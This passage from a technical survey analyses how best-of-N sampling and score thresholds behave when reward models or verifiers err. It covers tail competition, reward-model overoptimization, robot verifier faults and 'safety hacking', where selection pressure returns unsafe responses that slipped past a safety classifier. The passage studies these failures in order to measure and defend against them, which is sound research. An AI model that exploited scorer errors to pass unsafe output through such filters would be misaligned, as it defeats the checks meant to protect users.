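| 2 | 65.5% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| 64 | 46.1% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 21.4% |

Both rules help at first, because correct answers score higher on average. But by 64 draws, best-of-N is no better than picking an answer at random, and by 1,000 it is right about a fifth of the time. This happens because incorrect answers' scores are more spread out, which makes very high scores more likely. A score of 5 is four standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer but only 3.3 for an incorrect one, so incorrect answers are about 13 times as likely to score above 5.

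### The contest between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyzes best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. Best-of-N succeeds only if the correct one scores higher. If a share p of the base distribution is correct, a large batch of N answers contains about pN correct answers and (1−p)N incorrect ones. As N grows, both top scores move into the upper tails of their distributions, and the rest of each distribution stops affecting the outcome.

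Going from one draw to two raises accuracy whenever the AUC is above 0.5, but accuracy at very large N depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. These two conditions combine to give four patterns. The last two columns show which group has the higher mean and which has the larger spread when scores are Gaussian.

| Pattern | From one draw to two | Limit for large N | Higher mean | Larger spread |
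|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises | 100% | Correct | Correct |
| Delayed improvement | Falls | 100% | Incorrect | Correct |
| Rise, then decline | Rises | 0% | Correct | Incorrect |
| Steady decline | Falls | 0% | Incorrect | Incorrect |

With Gaussian scores, the group with the larger spread accounts for nearly all selections once N or the threshold is high enough, even if its mean is lower. The means determine the limit only if the spreads are equal, as they are when errors are independent of quality.

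For Gaussian scores, accuracy can't follow a more complicated path than these four. The logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct is a quadratic function of its score, so the quality curve changes direction at most once. The shape theorem of Gui and colleagues then implies that best-of-N accuracy also changes direction at most once.

Accuracy can also settle between 0% and 100% if neither tail dominates. According to the paper, this should be very rare, because with Gaussian scores it requires the two distributions to be identical. It is less rare with exponential tails. For example, accuracy plateaus at 73% under independent Laplace errors because the two tails differ only by a constant factor.

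Heavy-tailed scores can be harmless when correct answers have the heavier tail. Suppose correct answers exceed a high score t with probability t^(−2) and incorrect answers with probability t^(−3). Both tails are heavy, but the highest correct score grows roughly as N^(1/2) and the highest incorrect score only as N^(1/3). Best-of-N therefore becomes more reliable as N grows, and its error rate falls as N^(−1/2).

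### The turning scale

In the pattern where accuracy rises and then declines, one would like to know how many draws are too many. The highest of N Gaussian draws lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with subscript c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The two maxima are about equal when

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 ln N),

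and solving for N gives the turning scale

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In the example above, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so N* is e², or about 7 draws. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and N* is e⁸, or about 3,000 draws. Halving the difference in standard deviations raises N* to the fourth power.

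The paper presents N* as a rough scale rather than the exact best N, and reports that it agreed well with the best N in simulations. N* works well in the first example, where accuracy peaks at N = 5. In the second, accuracy peaks at 74% with about 30 draws. N* is about 3,000, a hundred times too many, and accuracy has fallen to 63% by then.

Two errors in the formula partly offset each other. Accuracy starts to fall well before the two maxima are level, so a formula for the N at which they are level tends to give a larger N than the one where accuracy peaks. But √(2 ln N) overstates the maximum, which makes the formula underestimate the N at which they are level. For seven draws, it gives 1.97 standard deviations, while the true average maximum is 1.35. Best-of-N accuracy doesn't fall to 50% until about 64 draws in the first example and tens of thousands in the second.

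The formula also does not account for p, the fraction of answers that are correct. Replacing N with pN for the correct maximum and (1−p)N for the incorrect one corrects for this. In the first example, the level point moves to about 15 draws if half the answers are correct and about 1,900 if 90% are. If only 10% are correct, there is no level point because the incorrect maximum leads at every N, though a second draw would still raise accuracy from 10% to 13.8%. The researchers left this correction out of the early-stopping rule they built on N* because it hardly changed the rule's accuracy.

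### A rising threshold with the same scores

Threshold conditioning has the same limits. As the cutoff rises, the share of passing answers that are correct tends to 100% if correct answers have the larger spread and to 0% if incorrect answers do.

For a threshold, one can calculate exactly where selection stops being better than none. This is the cutoff that correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to pass, so it lies the same number of standard deviations above both means. That number is

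z = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w − σ_c).

The top fraction at this cutoff is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z, regardless of what share of the answers is correct. In the first example z is 2, so any cutoff stricter than the top 2.3% does worse than no selection. In the second z is 4, so only cutoffs stricter than about the top 1 in 32,000 do worse. The turning scale, e^(z²/2), depends on the same ratio.

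The formula for z also applies when incorrect answers have the higher mean score and correct answers have the larger spread. The effect is then reversed, so cutoffs looser than z do harm and stricter ones help. An operator who tested only moderate cutoffs would wrongly conclude that the scorer was useless.

### How quickly correct answers win

Even when correct answers have the larger spread, best-of-N improves much more slowly than it would with a perfect scorer. With Gaussian scores, the error rate falls only as a power of N, apart from factors that change more slowly, whereas a perfect scorer's error rate, (1−p)^N, falls exponentially with N.

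The paper's main formula for this power is an approximation that replaces the distribution of each maximum with its large-sample limit from extreme value theory. With r = σ_c/σ_w, the resulting error rate falls roughly as N^(−2(r−1)).

A direct calculation gives a different power. Measured in standard deviations of the incorrect scores, the highest correct answer lies about r·√(2 ln N) above the mean. A single incorrect answer exceeds that level with probability of about e^(−r² ln N), which equals N^(−r²). The batch contains a number of incorrect answers proportional to N, so the chance that at least one of them wins falls roughly as

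N · N^(−r²) = N^(−(r²−1)).

The paper's appendix gets the same power from a longer derivation that doesn't use the extreme-value approximation. The two powers differ by (r−1)², which is negligible when the spreads are similar. They are 0.20 and 0.21 for r = 1.1, but 2 and 3 for r = 2, where doubling a large N divides the error rate by about eight instead of four.

The approximation is too pessimistic because it overstates the chance that an incorrect answer scores far above the usual incorrect maximum. This happens because the limiting distribution of a Gaussian maximum has an exponential upper tail, while a Gaussian tail falls faster. The approximation still fitted the paper's simulations well.

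### Noise that varies with quality

Gui and colleagues proved a similar result for quality that varies by degrees instead of being right or wrong. They assume that quality is bounded and that errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(q) that depends on the candidate's quality q. If one quality level has noisier scores than every other, the average quality of candidates with score s approaches that level as s grows. The average quality of candidates chosen by either selection rule has the same limit.

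They call this "scale beats shift". A candidate of quality q needs an error of s − q to reach a score of s, and the logarithm of the error's density at that point contains the term

−(s − q)² / (2σ(q)²).

At high scores, a change in σ(q) changes this term by an amount that grows as s², while a change in the q of the numerator changes it by an amount that grows only as s. A small difference in noise between two candidates therefore eventually outweighs even a large difference in quality as the score rises.

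If the worst candidates have the noisiest scores, strong selection returns the worst candidates. This can happen when errors are proportional to the absolute value of quality. If quality runs from −3 to 2, for example, candidates near −3 have the largest errors, so they take the top ranks as selection gets stronger. If a scorer is instead most erratic on mediocre candidates, strong selection returns mediocre candidates, which is an improvement only if their quality is above the base distribution's average.

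Gui and colleagues simulated 12 settings of this kind, in which quality had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In six, noise increased with quality, and best-of-N performed best at N = 512, the largest N they tried. In the other six, noise was largest for the worst candidates. Performance clearly declined in four of these, and the largest fall, of 1.94 standard deviations, took best-of-N below random selection. In one of the failing settings, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

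If the noise levels are similar, the limit can apply only at extremely strict cutoffs. Suppose good candidates have quality 1 and noise of 1, and bad candidates have quality 0 and noise of 1.2. By the formula for z, a cutoff is worse than no selection only if it accepts fewer than 1 in 3.5 million candidates. The theorem matters in practice mainly when the noise differs a lot between quality levels or the gap in average scores is small.

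### Errors coupled to quality

Dependence does not always cause this kind of failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied threshold conditioning when quality and error are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high cutoff m, the average quality of passing candidates is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that quality varies more than the error does, so a is larger than b. The covariance c cannot be larger in size than √(ab), so a + c is positive. With light tails of this kind, average quality therefore grows without limit as the cutoff rises, and dependence changes only how fast it grows. The correlation between score and quality among the passing candidates still tends to zero, as it does with independent Gaussian errors.

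Jointly Gaussian errors are harmless here because their spread is the same at every quality level, whereas in the earlier examples it changed with quality. The covariance changes only the average error, so a candidate of quality q scores (1 + c/a)·q plus zero-mean noise that is independent of q. This is the independent model with quality multiplied by a constant.

If the error varies more than quality, a + c can be negative, and stricter selection then lowers average quality without limit. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, candidates in the top 1% of scores average 0.94 standard deviations below the base average. This failure is easy to notice because score and quality have a correlation of −0.35 across the whole base distribution. A scorer whose errors merely have a larger spread on bad candidates can look good on average and fail only among the highest scores.

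Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that negative covariance raises the average quality of candidates that score above a given cutoff. But it also narrows the range of scores, so fewer candidates pass that cutoff. If we select a fixed top fraction instead, negative covariance usually lowers the average quality. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the average quality of the top 1% of candidates is 2.39 standard deviations above the base when c is 0.3, but 1.97 when c is −0.3.

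Dependence matters much more in their heavy-tailed example, where quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and better candidates tend to have smaller errors. If the error had an equally heavy tail but were independent of quality, strict selection would return average quality to 1. When errors depend on quality, average quality falls to 0, the lowest possible value, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors, which occur mainly on candidates of very low quality.

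Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2). A cutoff at the top thousandth then gives an average quality of only about 0.001. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that quality falls faster as the cutoff rises if the error's tail is lighter. But with a lighter tail, fewer candidates pass each cutoff. For a small enough top fraction, average quality is about equal to that fraction, however heavy the tail. Both selection rules depend on ranks, so in this example the coupling between error and quality affects them more than the exact weight of the tail does. This is a single constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi do not prove a general theorem for coupled heavy-tailed errors.

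### A safety cutoff followed by best-of-N

Some systems use the two rules in sequence. They discard every response that a safety classifier scores below a cutoff, then use best-of-N to return the remaining response with the highest score from a separate reward model. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied how errors in the two steps combine. They call it "safety hacking" when the system returns an unsafe response that passed the cutoff. If no response passes, the system returns nothing, which does not count as safety hacking.

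The second step is another contest between two maxima, this time between the safe and unsafe responses that passed the cutoff. For any reward level t, let A be the chance that a base response is safe, passes and has a reward score above t, and let B be the same chance for an unsafe response. If a batch contains no response of the first kind and at least one of the second, the system must return an unsafe response. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

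(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N.

If 1% of base responses are unsafe, pass the cutoff and outscore every safe response, best-of-N selects an unsafe response with probability 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. More generally, safety hacking becomes almost certain as N grows if, among responses that pass, the unsafe ones have a sufficiently heavier tail of reward scores than the safe ones. This is true even when all the errors are Gaussian, as long as true reward is bounded and the reward model's errors have a larger spread on those unsafe responses than on the safe ones.

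High average accuracy gives little protection against returning an unsafe response. In one construction by Wachi and colleagues, the generator writes only two responses, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe response has probability ε, narrowly passes the safety cutoff and has a slightly inflated reward score. As ε shrinks, the average errors of the safety and reward models tend to zero, but best-of-N still returns the unsafe response whenever it appears in the batch. With ε = 0.001, it appears in about 95% of batches of 3,000.

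They also simulated a case in which 39% of responses are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. Among the responses that pass, safe ones have a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's noise is 0.2 on safe responses and 1.0 on unsafe ones. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the passing responses kept the rate near 2.5%, so selecting by reward score caused the increase. When they set the noise to 0.2 for both groups, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 draws.

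Using a threshold for the second step wouldn't remove the problem. In this simulated case, 34% of the passing responses in the top 1% by reward are unsafe. However, the quantilizer guarantee also applies to the second step, so a looser reward cutoff limits how much the unsafe share can increase. Choosing at random from the top half of passing responses by reward can at most double that share.

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each request, Llama Guard 3 was the safety filter, and the HarmBench classifier judged which responses were actually unsafe. The table shows the results for two reward models, as percentages of the cases where the system returned a response.

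| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hacking, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Safety hacking, N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response passed, N = 256 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outscored the safe ones, N = 256 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The responses, filter and safety labels were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the responses. Unsafe responses had the heavier upper tail of reward scores with Beaver, while safe responses did with Skywork. A larger N made it less likely that only unsafe responses had passed the filter, but with Beaver it also made the top-scoring unsafe response more likely to outscore the top-scoring safe one, which more than cancelled this benefit. Another safety filter, ShieldGemma, gave a smaller increase with Beaver, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the responses it marked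 as unsafe may have been harmless.

Wachi and colleagues propose clipping the reward scores of the passing responses, then applying linear weights like those of InferenceTimePessimism, and prove a limit on safety hacking that does not grow with N. In their simulation, the safety-hacking rate at N = 8,192 fell from 99.96% to 1.5% at a cautious setting and to 15% at a much bolder one. But the weights can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has passed, and like other softened rules, they lose some of the benefit of a good scorer. With Skywork, the weighted rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N.

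## What has been measured in real scorers

In theory, best-of-N can keep improving, level off, or end up worse than no selection, depending on the scorer's errors. Experiments on real scorers have produced all three outcomes. Clear declines have occurred mostly with weak scorers, very large N, or scorers that researchers deliberately impaired.

### Declines against a simulated judge

The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the expense of human judgments, Gao et al. treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and then selected responses by the smaller models' scores.

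As N grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. Relative to the base distribution, it followed the curve

d · (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, then tested its predictions in a run with N up to 60,000.

On this curve, quality declines slowly after its peak. If the peak is at N = 100, best-of-1,000 keeps 92% of the peak gain and best-of-10,000 keeps 74%. Quality returns to the base level at four times the peak's KL divergence, which is about 5 million draws in this example.

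Larger scorers and more labels gave higher gold rewards, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, yet its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent Gaussian errors on Gaussian quality can't cause a decline. The errors must therefore have been non-Gaussian or dependent on quality, and the experiment doesn't show which. The judge was also a reward model of the same family as the scorers, so it may have shared some of their mistakes, in which case human judges would have seen a steeper decline.

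Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to find out how much selection a given amount of training data can support. Their judge had 70 billion parameters and their scorers 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 labelled pairs. With M pairs, the gain in gold reward grew roughly as

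√(min(ln M, KL)).

This law fitted the results closely (R² of 97–99%) for both best-of-N and exponential weighting. Once the KL divergence exceeds about ln M, stronger selection adds nothing and risks overoptimization. Because best-of-N has a divergence of about ln N − 1, the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of labelled pairs. The gain grows much more slowly, rising by only about a quarter when the number of pairs increases from 3,000 to 300,000.

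### The tails of scores and of errors

Heavy-tailed errors could explain a decline, so in 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling-7B-alpha. They collected scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and also had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model.

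They plotted the scores against the values expected from a Gaussian and from an exponential distribution. On the exponential plot, a heavy tail curves upwards and a tail lighter than exponential curves downwards. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the largest values by a value just below them and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail falls as x^(−a), the estimate stays near 1/a as the number of values included changes.

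Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly Gaussian. The exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never stabilized, so neither showed any sign of a heavy tail. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens also looked Gaussian. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier, but people don't normally select among random tokens.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the highest-scoring text reached only about 2.2. The Llama model would write that text about once in 10^582 attempts, so best-of-N would never draw it in practice. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, but its average score would be less than 0.03 higher.

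These tests measured scores rather than errors, because nobody labelled the texts for quality. The sample was also too small to reveal rare errors. If one text in 10,000 received a heavy-tailed error, 16,000 texts would contain only one or two such errors. The texts also began with different random tokens, so the tests pooled scores from many starting points, whereas best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt.

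*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* measures scoring errors more directly because it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. All incorrect answers have the same quality, so any spread in their scores is error. The paper fits several distributions to the scores of answers that Pythia-12B, an older language model, wrote to MATH problems. For incorrect answers scored by Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 23% of problems, a Student-t on 27%, and a skewed Gaussian on 43%. Allowing for skew improved the fit much more than allowing for heavy tails. However, the test measures fit across the whole distribution, so it provides little evidence about the top thousandth of scores.

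### How often accuracy falls

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Each task had about 500 prompts with 32 responses per prompt, and the responses came from four language models.

Accuracy was lower among the four highest-scoring responses than among all 32 in six of the 65 pairings of a task and a reward model. All six were on MBPP+, the programming task. The table shows the difference for each of the six in percentage points.

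| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus all 32 | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Four of the six scorers ranked pairs of programs less accurately than a coin toss would, and the other two were barely better than chance. None of them was an excellent classifier with a few disastrous errors among its highest scores. With the four worst scorers, choosing the higher-scored of two samples already gave worse results than taking a single sample. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in performance as N grew.

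The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-7B as the scorer, the top four programs were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five scorers showed the same reversal. So a scorer that passes a test with one generator may fail with another.

The incorrect programs that reached the top were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They were less likely to contain examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the high scores.

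Six in 65 is a low failure rate, but the study used only 32 responses per prompt, so it can't show what happens at N = 1,000. The count also changes slightly depending on how many responses are treated as the top. Using the top two adds one pairing, on the science questions, while using the top eight removes Eurus-7B.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used much larger batches, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. It tested six reward models from near the top of a public ranking. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score, but incorrect answers had a larger spread. If scores are Gaussian, this pattern makes accuracy rise and then decline as N grows.

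Yet average accuracy kept rising. The table shows accuracy over all problems for the four reward models with published figures.

| Reward model | N = 32 | N = 1,024 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 31.5% | 33.7% | 34.3% |

The published score statistics suggest two reasons why the 71% overstates the danger. On grade-school mathematics, the incorrect answers' scores were spread out mainly because some were very low, and best-of-N doesn't select low-scoring answers. In other cases, the scores of correct and incorrect answers had nearly equal spreads. For Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems, Skywork-Llama-8B gave correct answers a mean of 0.29 and a variance of 42, and incorrect answers a mean of −6.1 and a variance of 48. By the turning-scale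 formula, the highest incorrect score would match the highest correct score after about 10^44 draws.

Some individual problems got worse. Among the cases that the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B was about 16% up to N = 512, then fell to 13% at 2,048 and 4% at 8,192. With Llama-3.1-8B-RB2, it had already begun to fall by N = 64. The fall in average accuracy is partly a result of grouping together cases where selection failed. The figures at N = 8,192 also depend heavily on single responses, because more than half of the simulated runs draw the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses, which is then always selected.

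### A failure caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four reward models each scored the answers twice, with and without the question. Only one of the 16 combinations of task, scorer and format showed a statistically clear decline, which occurred when Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions.

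Leaving out the question could weaken a scorer, because a well-written answer to the wrong problem can then look right. To test this explanation, the researchers added two controls. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with a question from a different problem. The table shows the results for Tulu, with differences in percentage points.

| What Tulu scored | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% minus average | Best N | Loss by N = 256 |
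|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the loss of 6.0 points is statistically clear, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 8.8. With the placeholder, the question was just as completely hidden, yet the top 1% of answers were still better than average, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation.

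The answer-alone format also changed the text's role. Reward models for chat are built to score a user's message followed by an assistant's reply, but this format presented the answer as the user's message. Gui and colleagues call this change an important confound. It may well have been the main cause of the failure, although they didn't test it separately. If so, the failure looks more like a software mistake, which could also occur in a deployed system, than an inherent weakness of the scorer.

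A preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure, because the highest-scoring answers in the failing format were slightly shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to present a final answer in the required box. The same format did not always cause a failure. On GSM8K, Tulu ranked only 57% of pairs correctly without the questions, but its accuracy showed no clear decline.

### Errors in a robot's verifier

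In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied best-of-N selection in robot control rather than text, in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each. The score gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task.

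The robot was simulated, so the researchers could introduce errors into the verifier alone. They added noise of about 10 centimetres to predicted object positions, or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times under each condition.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, accurate verifier | 75 candidates, faulty verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
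| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Averaged over all tasks, selection with a faulty verifier still helped a little, but most of the safety benefit disappeared. Some groups had larger declines. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an arm predicted to respond too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and broken safety rules rose from 10% to 18%. In a longer set of runs, safe completion fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so they illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

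The clearest sign that selection favored overestimated actions came from a pan-placing task with noisy positions. When N increased from 5 to 75, the average predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

The researchers also replayed recorded decisions with the combination that Wachi and colleagues studied. They applied a cutoff to the noisy verifier's safety predictions, then used best-of-N on predicted progress among the movements that passed. This method chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. Part of the increase may be because no movement passed the cutoff in 268 decisions at N = 5, which the count leaves out, while at least one always passed at N = 75.

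Soft best-of-N helped modestly. With 75 candidates and the best of four temperatures for each measure, the results were as follows.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-N | Safe completion, soft | Rule broken, best-of-N | Rule broken, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

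Each completion rate comes from 600 runs and has a standard error of about two percentage points. Choosing the best temperature after seeing the results also biases the comparison in the soft rule's favor. Two of the soft rule's completion rates exceed the 49.8% that best-of-N reached with an accurate verifier. This could be chance, or an accurate forecast of the next few movements could be an imperfect guide to finishing the task safely.

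### Few comparisons of the two rules

The studies define failure differently, so their rates can't be combined. The table sets them side by side.

| Study | Rules tested | How often quality fell | Where the fall began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-N, reinforcement learning | The usual pattern at high KL divergence | Varied with the scorer |
| Gui and colleagues, PPE | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N | Bad top eighth in 6 of 65 pairings | After N = 1 or 2 |
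| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Best-of-N | 1 of 16 original conditions | After N = 4 |
| *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* | Best-of-N | Some problems, but not the overall averages shown | Often after several hundred draws |
| Khattar and colleagues | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N | Some groups of tasks, but not the overall average | Often between N = 5 and N = 30 |

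None of these experiments was designed to compare best-of-N with a threshold on the same score. The injury filter and the code-resampling study tested only accept-or-reject rules. The main direct comparison is still by Dorner and colleagues, who found that the threshold was more accurate at small budgets on GSM8K and MATH500.

Other recent work comes close. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested rejection sampling with 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts. A simple estimate from one round of verification predicted the gain in accuracy well, especially with ten attempts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used one verifier both for best-of-32 and for a rule that stops sampling once a score passes a threshold. The paper matched the average number of draws, as a fair test requires, but compared this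 rule only with other stopping rules, not with best-of-N.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses best-of-N and threshold conditioning mathematically. With many draws, a random choice among accepted answers is as accurate as the average accepted answer, while best-of-N is as accurate as the highest-scoring answers. The paper calls it "an empirical question" which accuracy is higher. It also reports that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Such answers would pass most cutoffs and rank near the top, so switching rules would do little to avoid them.

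The PPE results also allow a comparison that Gui and colleagues don't make, between best-of-32 and choosing at random from the top four of 32 responses, which is the batch version of a threshold. The expected accuracy of the random choice is the average accuracy of those four responses. For the four scorers where N = 1 was best, choosing from the top four was 3.9 to 15.7 points less accurate than a single draw, and best-of-32 was 4.5 to 17.1 points less accurate. Best-of-32 did worse than choosing from the top four with each of these scorers, by 0.6 to 5.7 points.

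Both rules used 32 draws, but the random choice selects less strongly. Its average score quantile is about the same as best-of-12's, and best-of-12 might have lost just as little. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of selection strength, a test would have to compare the rules at the same average quantile, on scorers whose top ranks are known to be bad. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

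## Whether a dangerous tail can be found before it does harm

Without further assumptions, tests at a smaller N or a looser cutoff can't show whether quality will hold up at a larger N or a stricter cutoff, because the candidates that determine the outcome at those settings have almost no effect on the test results.

### Why small budgets do not predict large ones

Accuracy at a cutoff does not depend on how the answers above it are ranked. Suppose a cutoff at the top 10% gives 90% accuracy, so correct answers above the cutoff make up 9% of the base distribution and wrong ones make up 1%. Reordering these answers does not change accuracy at this cutoff or any looser one. But a cutoff at the top 1% has zero accuracy if the wrong answers score highest, while a cutoff at the top 9% has 100% accuracy if the correct ones do.

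Dorner and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about the ROC curve. Tests up to some budget determine the curve to the right of the strictest cutoff tested, but not the part near the origin. As long as accuracy at that cutoff is above zero, two scorers can match every test result exactly, yet beyond the tested range one falls to 0% accuracy and the other rises to 100%.

If the ROC curve is concave, the collapse can't happen, because a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. In the example, accuracy can't fall below 90% as the cutoff tightens. But if accuracy was still rising at the strictest cutoff tested, it could level off at 90% or rise to 100%.

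The theorem for best-of-N is approximate, because even a small batch sometimes contains a top-ranked answer. Suppose a scorer's accuracy tends to some limit below 100%. For any tested budget n and any tolerance ε, there are two other scorers whose accuracy stays within ε of the original's for every N up to n. One then tends to 0% and the other to 100%. To construct them, Dorner and colleagues change the ROC curve only where the false positive rate is below

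δ = ε / ((1−π)n),

where π is the share of correct answers in the base distribution. With π = 0.5, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, δ is 0.00002. The scorer that eventually fails ranks the top-scoring 1 in 50,000 of the wrong answers above every correct one. These make up one base answer in 100,000, so a batch of 1,000 contains one only about 1% of the time. A batch of 100,000 contains one 63% of the time, and a batch of a million almost always does. If the original ROC curve is concave, the scorer that tends to 100% can have a concave curve too, so concavity doesn't make the upper limit predictable.

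A milder form of this problem appeared in their experiments. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3, after which their accuracies diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B verifiers performed equally well at small budgets but not at larger ones.

### How rare errors stay out of sight

The bound that Gui and colleagues proved on changes in the top fraction δ of the quality curve also shows how long a bad tail can stay hidden. Such a change affects best-of-N only when at least one of its N draws lands there, so it alters average quality by at most

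(range of quality) · (1 − (1−δ)^N),

which is never more than N·δ times the range. The first expression is exact when the change equals the full range throughout the top fraction.

For a δ of one in a million, the largest possible difference is 0.01% of the range at N = 100, 1% at N = 10,000, and 63% at N = 1,000,000. Such errors are therefore nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ.

The same bound limits the harm at small N, which is reassuring if quality runs from 0 to 1 but less so if the errors are severe. At N = 100, an error with a one-in-a-million chance per sample occurs in about one run in 10,000. If it does a million times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, its average damage per run equals that of 100 ordinary mistakes.

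Gui and colleagues also proved that no best-of-N curve measured up to a finite N can rule out a later decline. A small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually cancels the benefit of selection, even when the rest are Gaussian. If that share is small enough, it hardly changes the measured curve. Halving the share doubles the range of N over which the bound guarantees that the change stays this small.

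### How many draws an audit needs

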